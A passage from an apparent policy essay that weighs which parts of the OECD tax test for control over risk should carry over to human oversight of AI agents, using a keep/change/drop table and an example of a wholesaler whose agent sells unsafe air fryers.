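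For oversight, a company usually doesn't care which country the human is in. It wants the cheapest way to show that a human decided, which is to produce a record. In tax, another country's authority may lose revenue if the record is false, so it has a reason to pay for an investigation. But a shopper whose kitchen catches fire has no access to PrincipalCo's logs to check the record. A regulator that adopted the control test without an equivalent of the opposing tax authority would receive the records but lose much of the scrutiny they get in tax cases.

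The tax test's focus on senior staff would also be a mistake with AI agents, because the important choice may be a penalty that a junior engineer typed into the settings. A test that plants errors to see whether the overseer catches them is harder to pass by rearranging job titles, provided that someone outside the overseer's department chooses the errors.

### What to keep, change and drop

The table sets out how the OECD's conditions would apply to the oversight of an AI agent.

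| Condition in the tax test | For oversight |
|---|---|
| **Keep** | |
| Competence, understanding and information for the particular risk | The same, for each kind of harm |
| Actually making the decision, before the outcome is certain | The same, so approval after the agent has committed the company doesn't count |
| Power to set objectives for outsourced work, assess it, and change or end it | The same, for both the agent and any automated check |
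| **Change** | |
| Risk means uncertainty about the company's own results | Risk includes harm to anyone the agent affects |
| A company must have control | A person must have it, or a team that shares what it knows |
| Any control that meets the definition, or else the most control in the group | Enough control to keep the harm below a stated limit |
| **Drop** | |
| The analysis starts from the company named in the contract | It starts from the harm and works back to the people who could have prevented it |
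| A company passes if independent companies manage a comparable risk in a comparable way | Common practice is no defence |
| The company can afford the loss | The overseer doesn't need to be able to pay |

Starting from the contract makes sense in tax because companies are free to agree who bears a risk. But if an investigator looking into an AI agent's decisions started from the named overseer, they might check that the overseer was competent and never find the engineer who doubled the agent's spending limit.

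The comparison with independent companies has a similar fault. If every wholesaler let an agent choose its suppliers after one short meeting, the practice would pass the comparison, even though it puts customers at risk who had no say in it.

The case for dropping the financial capacity condition is the least obvious. The manager doesn't need half a million euros of her own to judge whether air fryers are safe. But her employer's money matters to the people whose kitchens burn, and a company too poor to pay for damage has less reason to prevent it. That is a good argument for compulsory insurance, but PrincipalCo could buy insurance without anyone checking whether the air fryers are safe.
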